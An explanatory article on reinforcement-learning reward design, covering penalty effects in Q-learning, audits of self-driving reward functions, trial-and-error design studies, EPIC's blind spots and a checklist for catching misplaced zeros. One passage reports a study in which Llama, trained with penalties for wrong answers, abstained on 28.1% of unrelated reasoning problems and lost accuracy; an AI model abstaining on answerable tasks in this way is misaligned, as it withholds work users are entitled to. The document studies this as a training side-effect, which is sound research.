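Under some conditions, a penalty in Q-learning teaches an agent only to avoid the penalized action. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 10 and γ is 0.9. The last step to the goal is worth 10, the one before it 9, and the one before that 8.1, so the agent learns to approach from far away. Now suppose a pit gives −10, and the agent can always turn away from it for a reward of 0. The step into the pit is worth −10, but the state beside it is worth 0 because Q-learning values a state by its best action. The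 penalty therefore doesn't affect the value of earlier steps, and the agent learns only not to step into the pit.

This difference comes from the agent's ability to avoid the pit at the last moment. If the agent had a 10% chance of slipping in whenever it stood beside the pit, that position would be worth −1, and the agent would learn to keep its distance. The difference also doesn't depend on negative numbers. If the task never ended, adding 20 to every reward would make the pit's reward positive without changing the agent's preferences. The calculation therefore supports a distinction between seeking a rare good outcome and avoiding a bad one that is easy to escape, not between positive and negative rewards as such.

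The evidence supports Turner's reply on whether zero matters during learning. Chung and colleagues' comparison of two baselines with equal variance shows that variance can't be the whole explanation. The convergence proofs for ordinary gradients are closer to the opposing view. These results concern which action an agent settles on, and they don't show that it has acquired a different kind of motive.

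Caution learned from penalties can also spread well beyond the training task. Gao and colleagues trained Llama on factual questions with three fixed scores, then tested it on the reasoning problems in BIG-Bench Hard. It abstained on 28.1% of them, up from 2.1% before training, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. However, the model may have carried over the habit of saying "I don't know", which the group average had turned into a rewarded action, rather than caution learned from penalties. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the training both penalised wrong answers and reinforced abstentions.

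Research on people suggests that they apply lessons from bad outcomes to new cases. In a computer game where players had to sample objects to find out whether they were good or bad, players learned the bad objects better and generalised more strongly from them to new objects. The researchers attributed the difference in learning to players getting information only about objects they approached. Players who mistook a bad object for a good one would try it and find out, but those who mistook a good object for a bad one would avoid it and never correct the mistake. The researchers attributed the stronger generalisation to a separate bias, in which resemblance to something bad counts for more than resemblance to something good.

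A direct test would be to train two identical agents without a baseline on a task of fixed length, shifting one agent's rewards to be all positive and the other's to be all negative. Once both behaved equally well, they would face new situations in which they could seek out the good outcome from further away or go out of their way to avoid the bad one. If they still behaved alike, the sign of the rewards would have affected only how they learned.

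## Checking a reward function for a misplaced zero

A designer can often find a misplaced zero in a particular task with only arithmetic, by imagining a few episodes, adding up the rewards each would earn, and checking that better episodes get higher totals. Finding out whether the sign of rewards shapes an agent's motives would take new experiments.

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. For ten of these, they tried to reconstruct the whole task: the rewards, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end an episode. Only one paper gave all of this information, so they wrote to the researchers behind the other nine.

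### Crashing or staying parked

Their simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would rather the car stayed parked, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the drive that crashed a higher return. (In the tenth task, collisions were apparently impossible.) The table shows undiscounted returns for four of the nine.

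| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving simulator, 1 km | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout, 125 m | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving at a target speed, 1 km | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection, 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the first task, the car earns 1 for every metre of progress. Total damage in a collision subtracts 0.00002 and ending up in the wrong lane subtracts another 2, so the car keeps nearly all the reward it earned before the crash. In the city-driving task, a crash subtracts 1, the reward the car earns in a tenth of a second at the right speed.

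All seven reward functions that failed the test reward the car at each step for something like speed, progress or distance from other vehicles. The two that passed give no reward for driving itself and subtract a small amount at each step.

One of the seven was written for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also had to assume some speeds and route lengths, but they expect other reasonable choices to give the same qualitative results.

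### How many crashes a reward function accepts

A reward function can rank these two drives correctly and still accept far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point, the success rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same return on average. If a share p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, the two are equal when

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

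Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(parked)].

A crashed trip covers half the route, so the distance driven per crash is this number plus 0.5, multiplied by the length of the route.

For the intersection task, the formula gives 9.1/1.8, or about five successful crossings per crash. Driving earns more than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 0.11 km. The other reward function that passed the first test sets the limit at one crash every 1.02 km, and none of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. That limit allows about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometer as Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The estimate is rough because it multiplies the crash rate for the age group by a general figure for the effect of alcohol, but a factor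 of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error.

Changing the time limit can also move the indifference point, as the intersection task shows. The parked car gets −1 because it loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds until the episode ends at 20 seconds. In a version of the task where obstacles block the view, the limit is 60 seconds, so the parked car gets −3. If the other returns stayed the same, the indifference point would be a crash every 47 metres, even though the penalty for crashing hadn't changed.

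One objection to demanding human-level safety is that an agent crashes often early in training. With a realistic crash penalty, it may correctly learn that it drives too badly to set off, so it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the final reward function describes the task people want done.

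### Adding an offset to a driving reward

Suppose a 10 km trip takes 600 seconds. Arriving earns 10, a crash earns −990, and everything else earns 0. A parked car therefore gets 0, and the agent is indifferent between driving and parking at 990/10, or 99 successful trips per crash. Counting the crashed trip as half a trip, that is 99.5 × 10, or 995 km per crash.

An offset of c per second adds 600c to the total reward for a successful trip and 300c to the total for a crashed one. For a parked car, it adds 1,200c if the designer runs the simulation until a time limit of 1,200 seconds, but nothing if declining the trip ends the episode at once. The table gives the distance per crash at which driving and parking earn the same.

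| Offset per second | Parked until the time limit | Trip declined at once |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.5 km | never drives |
| −0.1 | 134 km | never drives |
| −0.01 | 618 km | 2,488 km |
| 0 | 995 km | 995 km |
| +0.01 | 2,503 km | 622 km |
| +0.1 | never drives | 142 km |
| +1 | never drives | 16 km |

"Never drives" means that parking earns more than a perfectly safe trip. In the first column, parking produces the longest episode, so a negative offset favors driving and a positive one favors parking. In the second column, parking produces the shortest episode, so the effects reverse. A designer who knows only the sign of the offset can't tell which choice it favors.

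The offsets can be small because arriving earns only 10 more than parking. An offset of 0.01 per second adds up to 6 over a successful trip, but it moves the indifference point by hundreds of kilometres or more.

Discounting complicates the check. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calculates how quickly rewards fade for a driving agent that acts every 0.1 seconds. With γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away counts for 10% of its value, and one 46 seconds away for 1%. At the start of the invented trip, the reward for arriving would count for almost nothing. The returns are therefore worth calculating twice, once without discounting to see whether the reward describes the task, and once with the training discount to see what the agent is likely to learn.

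### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Many designers never do these calculations. They write a reward function, train an agent, look at what it does, then adjust the numbers and retrain. All eight groups of authors who told Knox and colleagues about their design process had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92% had done the same for their most recent reward function.

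In one study, 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. Participants chose the algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

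In the hardest layout, with food and water in opposite corners, 53% of the participants wrote reward functions whose best policy did not match the task. With food and water in adjacent corners, 17% did. Booth and colleagues also looked for rewards that suited one algorithm at the expense of others, among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice was valid in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward function that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's discarded function scored 138,092 with DDQN, a variant of DQN, while the final one scored 1,031. Some participants may have made both mistakes, but these figures don't show how many.

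The invalid rewards usually came from participants grading how good each state was. Eighty-three percent of the participants ranked the four states this way and gave the better ones higher numbers, while only 30% mentioned that the rewards would add up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the ranking seems reasonable.

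Another participant recognised this danger, remarking that if the agent got a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, it would collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. The same participant also wrote a reward function that gave +0.5 for that state, and it failed in the hardest layout. It failed because the gaps between the rewards were wrong, not because the +0.5 was positive. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so subtracting 0.5 from all four rewards would make that reward zero without changing the best policy.

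Designing a reward by trial and error can also hide a misplaced zero. If a negative offset makes one algorithm explore better, a designer who judges by training results will keep it, even if it makes ending the episode early attractive in some situation the tests never reached. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to specify the task and one to tune as a training aid.

### What EPIC leaves out

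Adding up rewards by hand gets harder when the reward function is a neural network trained on human choices. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance between two reward functions, called EPIC, that works without training an agent on either. It first replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γ × m(s′) − m(s) − γ × m̄.

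Here m(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in s and landing in a random state, and m̄ is the average of m over all states. If the designer adds c to every reward, the four terms change by c, γc, −c and −γc, which add up to zero. Potential-based shaping also cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is the square root of (1 − ρ)/2, which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

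EPIC assigns a distance of 0 to two reward functions that differ only by a constant. This is correct for the tasks Gleave and colleagues assume, which use discounting and never end. It can be badly wrong when episodes can end, because adding a constant can then change the best policy. EPIC treats all seven driving rewards in the last table as the same, although some of them keep the car parked forever and another makes driving worthwhile even with a crash every 6.5 km. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still lists adding a constant among the changes that preserve the best policy.

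A designer can make EPIC sensitive to a misplaced zero by adding an explicit state for the end of the episode, fixing its reward at 0, and including transitions into it in the sample. The offset c then no longer cancels, and it lowers the adjusted reward for a step that ends the episode by γc relative to other steps. But if only one sampled step in a thousand ends an episode, the correlation may hardly change.

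Correlating the returns of whole episodes is more direct. For the three invented drives, with parking until the time limit, an offset of −1 lowers the correlation with the original returns to 0.61, which gives a distance of 0.44. Gleave and colleagues tested this measure but preferred EPIC, because harmless shaping can distort the correlation when episodes start in different states.

Both measures also depend on the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function that matched the true one except at a remote spot, where it gave more reward than the goal. On transitions from an expert's runs, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005. Mixing in random behaviour raised the distance to 0.397. An agent trained on the faulty reward scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no distance built like EPIC is sound, so a small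 distance isn't enough to validate a reward function.

### A checking procedure

The first three steps need no training.

1. List every way an episode can end, and calculate the return for each. The list should include success, each kind of failure, the time limit, a shutdown and a refusal to start. This catches early exits, such as the overloaded motors that ended the penalties for Kobayashi's robot. Knox advises against treating a time limit as a true ending if it is only a convenience of the simulator.

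2. Calculate the return for doing nothing and for the most profitable loop, up to the time limit or forever. This catches positive circuits and agents that stall. With an offset of +0.1 in the driving example, circling the block for 1,200 seconds earns 120 and arriving earns 70.

3. Compare trajectories of different lengths that people can easily rank, then mixtures of success and failure, as in the indifference calculation. This catches a hidden offset, including one in a reward model that learned only from clips of equal length. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward function's ranking matches a person's, with the warning that the result is unreliable if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person really thinks.

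4. Retrain with a constant added to every reward, and score the agents on the original rewards. If episodes can end, add the closing payment described earlier so that the best policy stays the same. A large change in performance then points to a fault in learning, such as poor starting estimates or a value network that has to learn a large constant. Repeating the test with a second algorithm shows whether the reward function suits only the first.

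5. Record the signs that remain after the algorithm has subtracted its baseline, especially for actions known to be bad. If these often come out positive, the agent is making committal updates, or a group of failures is reinforcing whichever answer failed least. The record should also include any earlier processing of the rewards. Knox warns about clipping, which cuts every reward to a fixed range. Clipping the original driving rewards to between −1 and 1 would make a crash cost only as much as an arrival earns, and the indifference point would fall from 995 km per crash to 15.
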